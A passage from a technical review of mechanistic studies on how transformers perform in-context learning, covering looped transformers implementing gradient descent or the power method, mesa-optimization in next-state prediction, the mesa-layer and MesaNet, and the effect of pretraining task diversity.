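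$$Y_{t+1}=F(Y_t+E),\qquad Y_0=0 .$$

Adding $E$ at every loop keeps the examples available to the block. Gradient descent needs them throughout too, since each step uses the same $S$ and $b$. When Yang and colleagues supplied the prompt only at the start, the error grew quickly once the model ran for more loops than in training.

Training runs the block for $b$ loops and scores the predictions from the last $T$. With 12 loops, the looped model had the same effective depth as the ordinary transformer but was less accurate. Models trained with too few loops also tended to diverge when run for more loops than in training. A small $T$ hurt accuracy, and a large one could make training unstable. For linear regression in 20 dimensions, Yang and colleagues chose $b=20$ and $T=15$.

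The looped model was about as accurate as the ordinary transformer and close to least squares in accuracy. It matched the ordinary transformer on decision trees and small neural networks and did better on sparse regression, where only 3 of the 20 true weights are nonzero. With 40 examples, its error on the sparse task was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the ordinary transformer. In a test with 10-dimensional inputs, the looped model also needed fewer distinct training prompts.

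A version trained with 30 loops reached a stable answer before the last loop and kept it when run for longer. A convergent algorithm behaves this way, but the training loss directly rewards this behavior because it penalizes errors at each of the last 15 loops. A network that found the answer by a shortcut and then held it would also have a low loss. The model's error also leveled off well above rounding error, as it did in the deep transformers of Liu and colleagues.

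The looped model probably does not take one plain gradient step per loop, because it converges too quickly. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, 20 such steps with a fixed step size would leave a squared error more than 10% of that from always predicting zero. Garg and colleagues measured 2% for the ordinary transformer, which the looped model matches. Models trained with fewer loops also converged in fewer loops, up to a point, so the speed depended on training.

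Yang and colleagues also tested the model on other data. It did better than the ordinary transformer on inputs that varied more in some directions than in others, but worse on inputs three times as large as those in training. They conclude that it imitates an algorithm only on its training distribution. The failure on large inputs is weak support for this conclusion, because gradient descent with a fixed step size would also fail on them.

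They also trained probes on every loop to recover $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights. In the looped model, the probes recovered both more accurately with each loop, while in the ordinary transformer their accuracy peaked around layer 10 and then fell. This suggests that the looped model refines its solution gradually, but these probes, like those of Akyürek and colleagues, do not identify the algorithm.

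### A proof for looped linear attention

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved what the best looped model does in a simpler case, one layer of linear attention applied $L$ times to noiseless regression problems. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the true weights are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and there are more examples than dimensions.

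Most of the layer's weights are fixed at zero. Training can change only a matrix $A$, which compares the inputs, and a vector $u$, which adds input information to the labels. When $u=0$, each loop is a step of gradient descent preconditioned by $A$, for any value of $A$. According to the theorem, $u$ is exactly zero and $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ at the global minimum of the training loss, provided that each prompt has enough examples.

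The main idea is easiest to see when $\Sigma=I$. After $L$ loops, the implicit weight vector differs from the true one by $(I-AS)^Lw$. With very many examples, $S$ is almost the identity, and the average squared error is close to

$$\sum_i(1-a_i)^{2L},$$

where the $a_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. This is zero only when every $a_i$ is 1. The technical work lies in showing that the random differences between $S$ and the identity don't move the minimum far, even though the loss multiplies $S$ by itself up to $2L$ times. Gatmiry and colleagues do this by bounding the average of each power of $S$.

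The same formula explains why training succeeds even though the loss is not convex. The slope in each direction is proportional to $(1-a_i)^{2L-1}$, which is zero only at the minimum, $a_i=1$. Gatmiry and colleagues use this to prove a bound called gradient dominance: the squared gradient is at least $\tfrac1{16}$ times the loss raised to the power $(2L-1)/L$. Gradient flow therefore cannot stall while the loss is large. Near the minimum the slope becomes very small, especially with more loops. This fits their experiments, where $A$ took longer to converge when $L$ was larger.

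They prove convergence only for $\Sigma=I$ with $u$ held at zero, and only to the neighborhood of the minimum. (The proof also writes the loss as the average trace of $(I-AS)^{2L}$. This is correct when $A$ is a multiple of the identity and too small otherwise. The result about the minimum survives the error, but the convergence proof strictly covers only training that starts from such an $A$.)

For two loops in 10 dimensions, the bound on $A$ rules out $A=0$ only when a prompt has more than about $4\times10^{13}$ examples. In experiments with 5-dimensional inputs, however, $A$ came close to the identity even with fewer examples than dimensions.

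Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops, both on familiar data and on inputs with a different covariance. The single layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained had diverged when applied repeatedly. The likely reason for the difference is that training with several loops penalizes step sizes that are too large to repeat. With five loops, the loss contains the tenth power of $1-\eta\lambda$, so a single direction in which the steps overshoot can dominate the loss.

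Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks with every loop as long as the new covariance $S$ stays below about $2\Sigma$ in every direction. Inputs 1.5 times as large would break this condition, because they make $S$ 2.25 times as large. The condition is the usual step-size limit of gradient descent, so a failure on rescaled inputs would suggest here that the model had learned the algorithm.

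*Context Collapse* (2026) cites the theorem and describes the learned block as necessarily performing $L$ preconditioned gradient steps. That is true only within the family of weights that Gatmiry and colleagues allow. They hold $u$ at zero, so training can find only preconditioned gradient descent and has only $A$ left to learn. They also fix at zero the weights that would change the inputs between steps, which excludes GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues left those weights free, and training used them. The theorem therefore shows that training finds a good preconditioner for repeated gradient steps, but not that it would still find gradient descent if the weights allowed a faster method.

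The original analysis did not show that looping helps, because its bound on the final loss, of order $d^{5/2}L\,4^L/\sqrt n$, is higher than the loss of about $d^2/n$ that a single gradient step achieves. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, showed that looping does help when $\Sigma=I$. They use the fact that $S$ is very rarely far from the identity, instead of bounding the powers of $S$ one by one. The number of examples then only has to grow slightly faster than the number of dimensions, and with about $\log d$ loops the loss falls below any chosen power of $1/d$.

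### Writing out the intermediate weights

A model can also repeat its computation by writing out a chain of thought. Huang, Wang and Lee's main result concerns a single layer of linear attention used this way. Its task is to output the weight vector rather than the label of a query.

The prompt contains the examples and one extra token with the starting estimate $w_0=0$ and a constant 1. After each pass, the model appends a new token with its next estimate. The latest token supplies $w$ and the constant, so attention between it and example $i$ can give the score $x_i^\top w-y_i$, the error on that example. Multiplying each score by $-\eta x_i/n$ and adding up the results gives one gradient step. For the earlier examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), with a step size of 0.4, the model would append estimates of 1.6, 1.92 and 1.984, approaching the true weight of 2.

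Without written steps, the best such layer again takes a single gradient step. With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, its squared error is 35% of the error from always answering zero. With written steps, Huang, Wang and Lee prove that training by gradient flow leads the layer to the repeated gradient step above, and that about $\log d$ steps make the error very small. The proof assumes that the inputs and true weights are standard Gaussian, that there are slightly more examples than dimensions, and that the layer's weights start at zero outside the blocks the construction needs.

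Training from random weights gave the same result. In an experiment with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, all entries of the weight matrices went to zero except those used in the construction. Ten written steps brought the error close to zero, and it kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40. Small mistakes did not build up, because each gradient step also shrinks the error from earlier steps.

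However, the training data specified which algorithm to use. At each intermediate step, the model received the true gradient descent estimates so far and had to predict the next one. Only the last target was the true weight vector. The result is therefore no more evidence that training on final answers alone would lead to gradient descent than the results for models trained on single gradient steps and then iterated, such as Zhang and Cao's softmax layer.

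### Learning the power method from final answers

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives a proof for a looped model trained only on final answers, though for a different task. The model uses looped linear attention and is trained to find the leading principal component of a data matrix $X$, the direction in which the data vary most. The textbook power method starts from a random vector $a$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $XX^\top$, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. The multiplication stretches $a$ most along the leading direction, so its components in other directions gradually fade.

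Each loop of the model ends with a simplified layer normalization, which divides every token by its length. Under the conditions of the theorem, a loop computes

$$a\leftarrow\frac{(I+\rho XX^\top)\,a}{\|(I+\rho XX^\top)\,a\|},$$

where the number $\rho$ comes from the trained weights. The identity matrix is there because a layer adds its output to its input, and it slows the method down by preserving part of the old estimate. If the two largest eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ are 4 and 2, a loop with $\rho=1$ reduces the unwanted direction relative to the leading one by a factor of $3/5$, while the power method reduces it by $2/4$. Gradient descent on the training loss makes $\rho$ grow without limit, so the identity matters less and less and each loop approaches one exact step of the power method.

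Normalization makes this possible because a large $\rho$ would otherwise make the output explode. Wu, Zhang and Cao prove that a layer without normalization settles at a finite $\rho$ even when the training targets are single steps of the power method. When they looped the trained layers, the one without normalization converged more slowly.

They describe the result as an "algorithmic implicit bias", because many methods can find principal components and training selects this one. But training had fewer methods to select from than that suggests. The proof assumes data whose distribution does not change under rotation, columns of length 1, and starting weights that are zero outside one block. From that start, symmetry keeps every active block a multiple of the identity, and training never activates the weights that would change $X$ between loops. Every model during training is therefore a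 slowed-down power method with a different $\rho$. Their experiments used the same starting weights, so they don't show whether random ones would lead to a faster method, as happened for regression with GD++.

### One block doing different work in different loops

In regression, a network's progress after each loop is hard to measure because different algorithms produce different intermediate estimates. Tasks that consist of following links have a known sequence of intermediate answers. Two studies from late 2026 used such tasks to examine what softmax models do in each loop.

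Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. During training, they scored only the final answer, not the intermediate nodes. They then used probes to find when each node on an eight-hop path became readable.

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress on eight hops |
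|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About two loops for the first hop, then roughly one hop per loop, with two hops in one later loop |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops within single loops |

The models use these intermediate states. Sesodia and colleagues copied the state from a run with one starting node into a run with another, partway through the loops. The model then finished the walk that belonged to the copied state. This shows that later loops continue from the state that earlier loops produced, which the layerwise comparison of Fu and colleagues does not test.

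The study also gives direct evidence that sharing weights favors stepwise computation. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed the task at the learning rate that suited the looped model, but solved it in four of five runs at a lower one. In those four runs, the nodes did not become readable in a steady sequence. At four hops, nearly all became readable only from layer 25 onwards. When Sesodia and colleagues also scored predictions from three intermediate layers, the nodes became readable more gradually in the ordinary model too.

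Their looped models receive a learned signal that identifies the current loop, which makes it easier for the block to compute different things in different loops. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the computation can vary without such a signal. They trained a two-layer block to follow eight links in a graph, using either six or eight loops. Within the same eight-loop model, some walks advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. Once a walk reached the target, further loops left the answer unchanged.

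They then froze a six-loop model and trained a linear map to adjust its hidden state before one additional loop. The map raised the share of cases in which that loop moved the answer one node further from 48% to 99.6%, and a second map made the same block move it two nodes with 98% accuracy. Each map acts on every token separately, so it cannot follow a link on its own. The block already contained both operations, and the hidden state determined which one it performed. Copying only the attention patterns from adjusted runs into unadjusted ones reproduced part of the effect.

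A looped regression model could vary in the same way. For example, its first loops could collect the examples and its later ones could refine an estimate. The number of loops in training may also determine how much each loop does, as it did for the hops and for the convergence speed in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In that case, one loop need not correspond to one step of any textbook method.

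### The missing loop-by-loop comparison

The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan et al., November 2026) points out that the proofs for gradient descent and the power method don't directly extend to practical softmax transformers. It proposes comparing a trained model's prediction after each loop with the corresponding step of preconditioned gradient descent, varying the input covariance, and repeating the test with both linear and softmax attention.

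No such comparison seems to have appeared for a trained looped softmax model. Yang and colleagues come closest, but they probed for the moment vector and the final weights, not for gradient descent's intermediate estimates. A fair test would have to allow several steps per loop and include GD++ and Newton iteration, because a looped model can repeat those updates just as easily.

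## Transformers trained to predict the next state of a system

In every model so far, the prompt was a regression problem with separate inputs and labels. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token of a sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues asked whether gradient descent also appears under this kind of training. They trained transformers to predict the next observation of a dynamical system, whose state changes by the same rule at every step.

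In the simplest version, each sequence has 50 observations in 10 dimensions, and

$$s_{t+1}=Ws_t+\text{noise}.$$

$W$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and every sequence has a new one. At each position the network receives $s_1,\dots,s_t$ and has to predict $s_{t+1}$. If it pairs each observation with the next one, it has $t-1$ regression examples and can estimate $W$ by minimizing

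$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\|^2 .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that the early layers of trained transformers form the pairs and the later layers minimize $L_t$ using its gradient. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term from the AI safety literature for an optimization algorithm that training produces inside a network.

### Forming pairs and solving the regression problem

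At first, the token at position $t$ contains only $s_t$. If an attention layer copies $s_{t-1}$ into it, the token holds both an input and its target. Von Oswald and colleagues call this token binding. A linear attention layer can then take one gradient step much as it does in ordinary regression, by summing the targets $s_i$, each weighted by $s_{i-1}^\top s_t$.

Suppose $W$ rotates the plane by 90 degrees and the observations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first pair's input, (1, 0), has a dot product of −1 with the latest observation, so the pair contributes −1 times its target, (0, 1). The second pair's input, (0, 1), has a dot product of zero with the latest observation, so that pair contributes nothing. With a step size of 1, the prediction is (0, −1), which is the correct next state.

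Further layers of the same kind do not simply take further gradient steps, because of the causal mask. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analyse this problem for ordinary regression examples. Without a mask, all positions share one implicit weight vector. With a mask, position $j$ has its own vector $w_j$, and each layer updates it by

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}(y_i-w_i^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

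The update to $w_j$ should use the error of $w_j$ on each example $i$, but the token at position $i$ holds the error of $w_i$, which depends only on the first $i$ examples. More layers don't remove this bias. With two noisy examples that share an input, (1, 2) and (1, 4), least squares gives a weight of 3. In the causal stack, $w_1$ converges to 2 and the first example's error goes to zero, so that example stops influencing the update. The second weight, $w_2$, then converges to 4, which fits only the second example. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, the weights the layers converge to follow online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks. With noisy labels, these weights may not reach the right answer even with infinitely many examples.

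Von Oswald and colleagues avoid the bias by leaving the pairs alone and changing the query instead. Let $A_t=\sum_{i<t}s_is_i^\top+\frac1\lambda I$, where $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. The ridge prediction is

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Bigl(\sum_{i<t}s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Bigr)A_t^{-1}s_t .$$

The layers first approximate $A_t^{-1}s_t$. In its basic form, the method repeats

$$q\leftarrow q+\alpha\,(s_t-A_tq),$$

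and a last layer multiplies the result by the sum in the ridge formula, which amounts to one gradient step on better-conditioned data. Each layer uses the original observations, so position $t$ never depends on an intermediate result from a shorter history.

With a constant $\alpha$ and a start at $q=0$, this method makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary gradient descent on the ridge loss, because both apply the same polynomial in $A_t$ to $s_t$. The full proposal also varies $\alpha$ between layers and adds a multiple of the last change in $q$, which makes it Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent with momentum. Its polynomial degree grows much more slowly than GD++'s.

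### Past observations in the first layer

The first prediction of the hypothesis is that training produces token binding. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer softmax transformer with feed-forward networks and layer normalization. They gave it one observation per token and trained linear probes on its first layer's output.

The probes at position 50 recovered observation 49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for earlier observations. The attention scores are consistent with this. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, first-layer heads attended almost entirely to the current or previous position, whatever the data.

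A second task hides part of the system's state. The network receives 5 numbers per step, but the state has 15, so a single observation is not enough to predict the next one. Without noise, three consecutive observations determine the state, since $3\times5=15$. In a network trained on this task, the probes could read the current observation and observations 46 to 49. That is more than the three needed without noise, which makes sense because extra observations help average out noise. Networks with larger hidden states kept more past observations.

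The third task applies a fixed nonlinear function to the state before multiplying by $W$, so the regression is linear only in the transformed state. Probes could decode the transformed current and previous states from early layers, and were more accurate on the outputs of the feed-forward networks.

These results are good evidence for the first stage but provide little evidence about the second. Any method that learns from past transitions has to pair each observation with the one that followed it. An induction head, for example, starts with the same copying step. It then looks up past inputs similar to the current one and returns what came after them, which is a kind of kernel smoothing.

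### Weights and intermediate results in linear attention

Von Oswald and colleagues studied the second stage alone by giving linear attention models tokens that were already bound. A single layer with two heads learned almost exactly one gradient step. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with a tuned step size, and the construction reproduced its outputs perfectly when the starting matrix was also adjustable. The result was the same for systems whose state shrinks over time (eigenvalues of $W$ between 0.3 and 0.9).

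In a six-layer model with four heads per layer, the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_OW_V$ together have 3,200 entries per head. After training, these matrices consisted of blocks close to multiples of the identity. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with its average diagonal value times the identity, which left 16 numbers per head. The compressed model had almost the same loss as the trained one, and so did a model with weights halfway between theirs.

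This shows that the trained network is simple, but not that it runs the proposed algorithm. Rotating every observation in a sequence gives another equally likely sequence, so no direction is special, and one would expect almost any good method to have blocks proportional to the identity. The evidence about the algorithm must come from the 16 numbers, which von Oswald and colleagues found difficult to interpret and could not match exactly to their construction. Lutz and colleagues later got further on matrix completion, where they reduced each layer to three numbers and recognized the GD++ update.

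Probes provided more specific evidence. One set predicted the next observation from each layer's hidden states, and another predicted a six-step approximation to the preconditioned query $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both became more accurate with depth and context length. The preconditioned query is a better target than the final weights or the final answer because a method can predict well without computing it. But GD++ also transforms the query by a polynomial in the data matrix, so its hidden states could contain much the same information.

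Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the six-layer model's errors at each position in the sequence with those of six steps of the proposed algorithm, and the two almost coincided. They had tuned the algorithm's constants for accuracy rather than to imitate the network, which makes the agreement more convincing. They did not run GD++ on the same task, so it is unclear how many other six-step methods would fit as well.

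They also tested a case in which the hypothesis predicts failure. When every sequence has the same $W$, the network can store $W$ in its weights and doesn't need to estimate it. A single layer then did far better than one gradient step, its weights had no clear structure, and the probes for the preconditioned query barely improved with depth. The probes therefore do not succeed on every network trained to predict sequences.

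Deep stacks did less well in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024), which trained linear attention with layer normalization on bound tokens in 5 dimensions. With up to three layers, the model was competitive with the same number of gradient steps, but with more layers gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. A complete softmax transformer did better than gradient descent. So the success of deep linear stacks depends on details such as normalization and the number of heads.

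### Softmax models with nonlinear blocks

In complete softmax transformers with ordinary tokens, both kinds of probe again became more accurate with depth. At every context length, a three-layer model's errors were close to those of three steps of the proposed algorithm, and a seven-layer model's errors were close to those of seven steps. The three-layer match is more informative because that model is further from convergence.

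The seven-layer model also matched the algorithm on the other two tasks when von Oswald and colleagues gave the algorithm the right features. These were several past observations joined together for systems with hidden states, and the true nonlinear function for nonlinear systems. A linear model of single observations did not describe the network's errors. This is evidence that the network learned suitable features, but it could fit a linear model to those features in more than one way.

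The network has seven layers and the algorithm has seven steps, but they cannot correspond one to one. The algorithm consists of six preconditioning steps and a final gradient step, each of which would take one attention layer. The network's first layer is used for token binding, so only six layers are left to do what the algorithm does in seven steps.

To check whether softmax attention behaves linearly here, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, then replaced that layer with it. They tested systems with 4 to 60 dimensions, using four observations per dimension. In high dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. Replacing the first layer did not work, as expected, because copying from one exact position requires sharply concentrated attention.

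This experiment is some of the best evidence against lookup in the later layers, since an induction head also needs concentrated attention. Lookup also gets less accurate as the dimension grows, because close matches become rare, while the error of regularized least squares hardly changes. But the researchers replaced only one layer at a time, and the linear substitutes were less accurate in low dimensions. The experiment supports the view that attention in these networks is nearly linear, but it doesn't show which linear-attention algorithm the layers carry out together.

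*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides independent evidence that transformers make least-squares predictions. After about 62 million training examples, a transformer's errors on new linear systems closely matched those of the pseudo-inverse solution at positions 2 to 7. This comparison covers only the predictions, not how the transformer computes them.

In a more distinctive test, von Oswald and colleagues gave ordinary regression prompts to a transformer trained only on dynamical systems. Each prompt was a sequence $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, with independent inputs $x_i$ and $y_i=Wx_i$. Token binding joins every pair of neighbours, so the network should treat both $x_1\to y_1$ and $y_1\to x_2$ as examples. With $n$ real examples, this adds $n-1$ false ones.

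Least squares on both sets predicts that the error will first rise, because the false pairs are misleading when there are few examples, and then fall, though not to zero. The real pairs are best fit by $W$ and the false ones by a matrix of zeros, so with many examples the combined fit approaches $W/2$, which leaves a quarter of the squared error of always predicting zero. The transformer's error also rose before it fell and followed a similar curve. It dropped considerably when the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained a separator token to place between examples.

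These results are hard to explain if the network only fitted its training task, because it had never seen such prompts and it made the specific mistake that the hypothesis predicts. They support the view that the network binds tokens and then computes something close to least squares, whichever iterative method it uses.

### When one gradient step cannot recover the system

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, prove under what conditions training leads a single linear layer to the one-step solution. Their sequences have no noise, and $W$ is diagonal with complex entries of magnitude one, so each coordinate rotates separately. The tokens are already bound, and the layer divides its sum by the number of pairs.

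Suppose the coordinates of the first observation are drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean zero and finite moments, such as a Gaussian. If all weights start at zero except two blocks, $aI$ and $bI$, gradient flow converges to a transformer that performs one step of gradient descent starting from zero. The data's symmetry keeps the gradients of all other weights at zero, and the loss as a function of $a$ and $b$ has no suboptimal points where gradient flow could stop.

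As in the proofs for looped models, the starting weights largely determine the algorithm. A layer with only these two blocks takes a gradient step, and training only sets the step size $ab$. But in simulations that started from random Gaussian weights, Zheng and colleagues also found diagonal matrices, although the step size then differed between coordinates.

The learned step can still predict poorly. For standard Gaussian starting states and very long sequences, its prediction is on average one fifth of the true next state. This happens because all observations in a sequence come from the same starting state, so the average squared size of coordinate $j$ stays at $x_j^2$, where $x_j$ is its starting value, however long the sequence gets. With independent inputs, it would approach 1.

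A step of size $c$ therefore predicts $cx_j^2$ times the right answer. Averaged over starting values, the squared error is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\bigl[x^2(1-cx^2)^2\bigr],$$

which is lowest at $c=\mathbb E[x^4]/\mathbb E[x^6]=3/15=1/5$. A coordinate that starts at 1 gets a prediction of 20% of its true value, and one that starts at 3 gets 180%. The squared error is 40% of that from always predicting zero. A single layer failed in the same way in regression when every prompt had a different covariance.

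The step works if all nonzero coordinates have the same magnitude. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a starting state with one nonzero entry, which is always $c_0$ or $-c_0$. The learned step size is then $1/c_0^2$, and the prediction approaches the true next state as the training and test sequences get longer.

When the starting state is always a vector of ones, the symmetry argument fails and the layer no longer learns plain gradient descent. In simulations, its two active matrices kept strong diagonals but became dense, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a form of preconditioning.

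In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove that the error of a class of single-layer linear transformers on noisy linear systems cannot shrink to zero. More layers can remove this limitation, since they also prove that transformers of logarithmic depth can achieve errors comparable to those of least squares. Neither result shows what transformers learn when they are trained.

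### Solutions without gradient descent

The one-step results depend on tokens that already contain pairs. Sander and colleagues also studied a single layer of linear attention that receives one observation per token and learns which positions to use. Their systems have no noise, and every matrix $W$ rotates the same planes, by angles that differ between sequences.

For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, trigonometry gives

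$$s_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;s_t-s_{t-1}.$$

The layer can obtain $\cos\theta$ by comparing the last two observations, without regressing over the whole history. Sander and colleagues prove that, with diagonal weight matrices and enough heads, every parameter setting with zero loss uses this relation. Training from random weights also led to this solution, with an arbitrarily small final error. A gradient step would have been less accurate than this relation, which works because every sequence rotated the same planes and had no noise. The random matrices used by von Oswald and colleagues have no such fixed planes.

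Another alternative is to count how often one state follows another. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) divided the values of a time series into bins and treated each bin as a symbol, much like a word. They trained two-layer softmax transformers with one head per layer on one system and tested them on another. The networks appeared to combine several past values into an estimate of the system's state, then predict from how often that state had led to others in the context.

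The number of past values that best described the predictions grew in proportion to the dimension of the tested system. The network's implied transition probabilities had nearly the same leading eigenvalues as the true system's. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, as one would expect from counting. Combining past values resembles token binding, but the second stage is different. The inputs are symbols instead of numerical vectors, so the next observation is not a linear function of the input tokens, and regression has no obvious advantage.

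### The mesa-layer

If trained transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, one layer that solves the problem exactly should be able to replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. It computes keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and a query $q_t$ as usual, but its output is $\hat\Phi_tq_t$, where

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{i\le t}\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2 .$$

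This is ridge regression from keys to values. The solution is $\bigl(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^\top\bigr)R_t$ with $R_t=\bigl(\sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^\top+\frac1\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}$. Inverting a new matrix at every position would be expensive, so the layer updates the previous inverse:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I .$$

For the keys 1, 2 and −1, with $\lambda=1$, $R$ starts at 1 and becomes 1/2, 1/6 and 1/7 after each key in turn. If the values are 2, 4 and −2, the sum of values times keys is 12 and the estimate is 12/7, or about 1.71, which is below the true slope of 2 because of the penalty. As $\lambda$ becomes very small, the layer turns into ordinary linear attention, apart from a constant factor.

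With bound tokens, one mesa-layer did slightly better than six layers of linear attention. With ordinary tokens, the best design was one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer. This hybrid did better than the seven-layer softmax transformer on all three tasks, though softmax models approached its accuracy as they got deeper. Models with two mesa-layers generally did worse than the hybrid, which fits the idea that softmax attention is useful for copying.

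The hybrid's success is only weak evidence that ordinary transformers solve a least-squares problem internally, though von Oswald and colleagues treat it as further support for that claim. Regularized least squares is the right method for these tasks, so a layer that computes it should do well whatever ordinary transformers do. The researchers also trained the hybrids from scratch instead of replacing layers in a trained transformer with a solver. Such a replacement would have tested whether the surrounding layers supply the inputs a solver needs and can use its output.

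In the paper's control experiment, where all sequences shared the same $W$, a model with a single mesa-layer also predicted very well, although the ordinary networks trained on that task showed no sign of the proposed algorithm. A built-in solver can therefore do well on a task that ordinary networks solve in another way.

The same problem affects their small language models. Two-layer hybrids essentially matched softmax transformers on a large collection of English text, and four-layer hybrids came closer to softmax transformers than linear-attention models did. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that such results are "not sufficient to make claims" about standard transformers, but take them as a hint that mesa-optimization might occur in those models.

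### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer has to process a sequence one position at a time, which makes training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced the recursive inverse with a conjugate gradient solver that works on many positions in parallel. They also added gates that let the layer gradually reduce the influence of older data. They then trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 30 solver steps per layer.

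At this size, MesaNet matched a transformer with the same overall design in average prediction quality on texts of the training length. It did better than the other recurrent models, many of which in effect take one gradient step per token. When the solver was allowed to stop once its error was small enough, it took about 9 steps on average, with no loss in quality.

The solver is built into MesaNet's architecture. Training determines the keys, values and queries, and hence which regression problem each head solves, but not how the head solves it. The results show that solving least squares exactly is useful for modelling language, but not that ordinary transformers learn to do it.

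MesaNet differed from the transformer in predicting better early in a text and worse later on. In the billion-parameter models, MesaNet averaged 41.8% on tasks that require recalling information from the context, compared with 52.3% for the transformer. Softmax attention keeps every past token available, while a mesa-layer compresses them into two matrices of fixed size, so an ordinary transformer can retrieve details that the mesa-layer's least-squares summary has lost.

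## The effect of the training tasks

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on a new task in every prompt, so they could only do well by learning from the examples in the prompt. If training reuses a fixed set of tasks, a network can also memorize them. The same architecture may then learn different algorithms, depending on how many tasks there are and how long training lasts.

### Training on a fixed set of problems

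Von Oswald and colleagues trained their single layer of linear attention on a fixed batch of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 problems, each of which kept the same examples and query throughout training. With very few problems, the trained layer did not match a gradient step. With about 2,048 or more, the match was almost perfect, even on rescaled inputs and targets.

The mismatch with few problems is probably ordinary overfitting. In 10 dimensions, the layer's prediction depends on about 120 independent numbers, nearly as many as there are query labels in the smallest batch. The 2026 paper *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* finds a similar pattern during training. With 10-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, the test loss rises when the task diversity is 10 and falls steadily when it is 100.

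Adding a feed-forward network gives the model more capacity to memorize. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a block on 8,192 problems, with a carefully tuned learning rate and batch size, the test loss rose sharply, then suddenly fell almost to that of gradient descent. They compare this to grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data.

### Memorized tasks or ridge regression

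A deep transformer can store a list of tasks and look them up, which a single linear layer cannot do. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when deep transformers do this. For training, they used only $M$ weight vectors, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 8 dimensions. Each prompt used one of these vectors, chosen at random, with 16 new inputs and new label noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$, so only the tasks repeated. The main network was a GPT-2 model with 8 layers, trained on 128 million prompts.

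They compared the network with two predictors. The memorizing predictor knows all $M$ training vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,w_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_m=\sum_i (y_i-w_m^\top x_i)^2 .$$

The other predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, the optimal choice for new tasks.

Suppose there is one input dimension and the training weights were 1 and 3. After the example (1, 2.8), the memorizing predictor estimates the weight as almost exactly 3, while ridge regression gives $2.8/1.25=2.24$. If the true weight is 2.2, more examples move the ridge estimate towards 2.2 but the memorizing estimate towards 3, the nearest training weight.

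Expanding $E_m$ shows that the memorizing predictor, like ridge regression, depends on the examples only through $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$. Detecting the moment vector $X^\top y$ in a network's hidden states with a probe therefore does not establish which of the two predictors the network uses.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression on both old and new tasks. Raventós and colleagues define the threshold between these behaviors by the effect of further training on the same tasks. Below the threshold, more training made the network more like the memorizing predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they extended training with larger batches or more steps. For a smaller network with four layers, it was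 between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it.

### Departure from the Bayes-optimal answer

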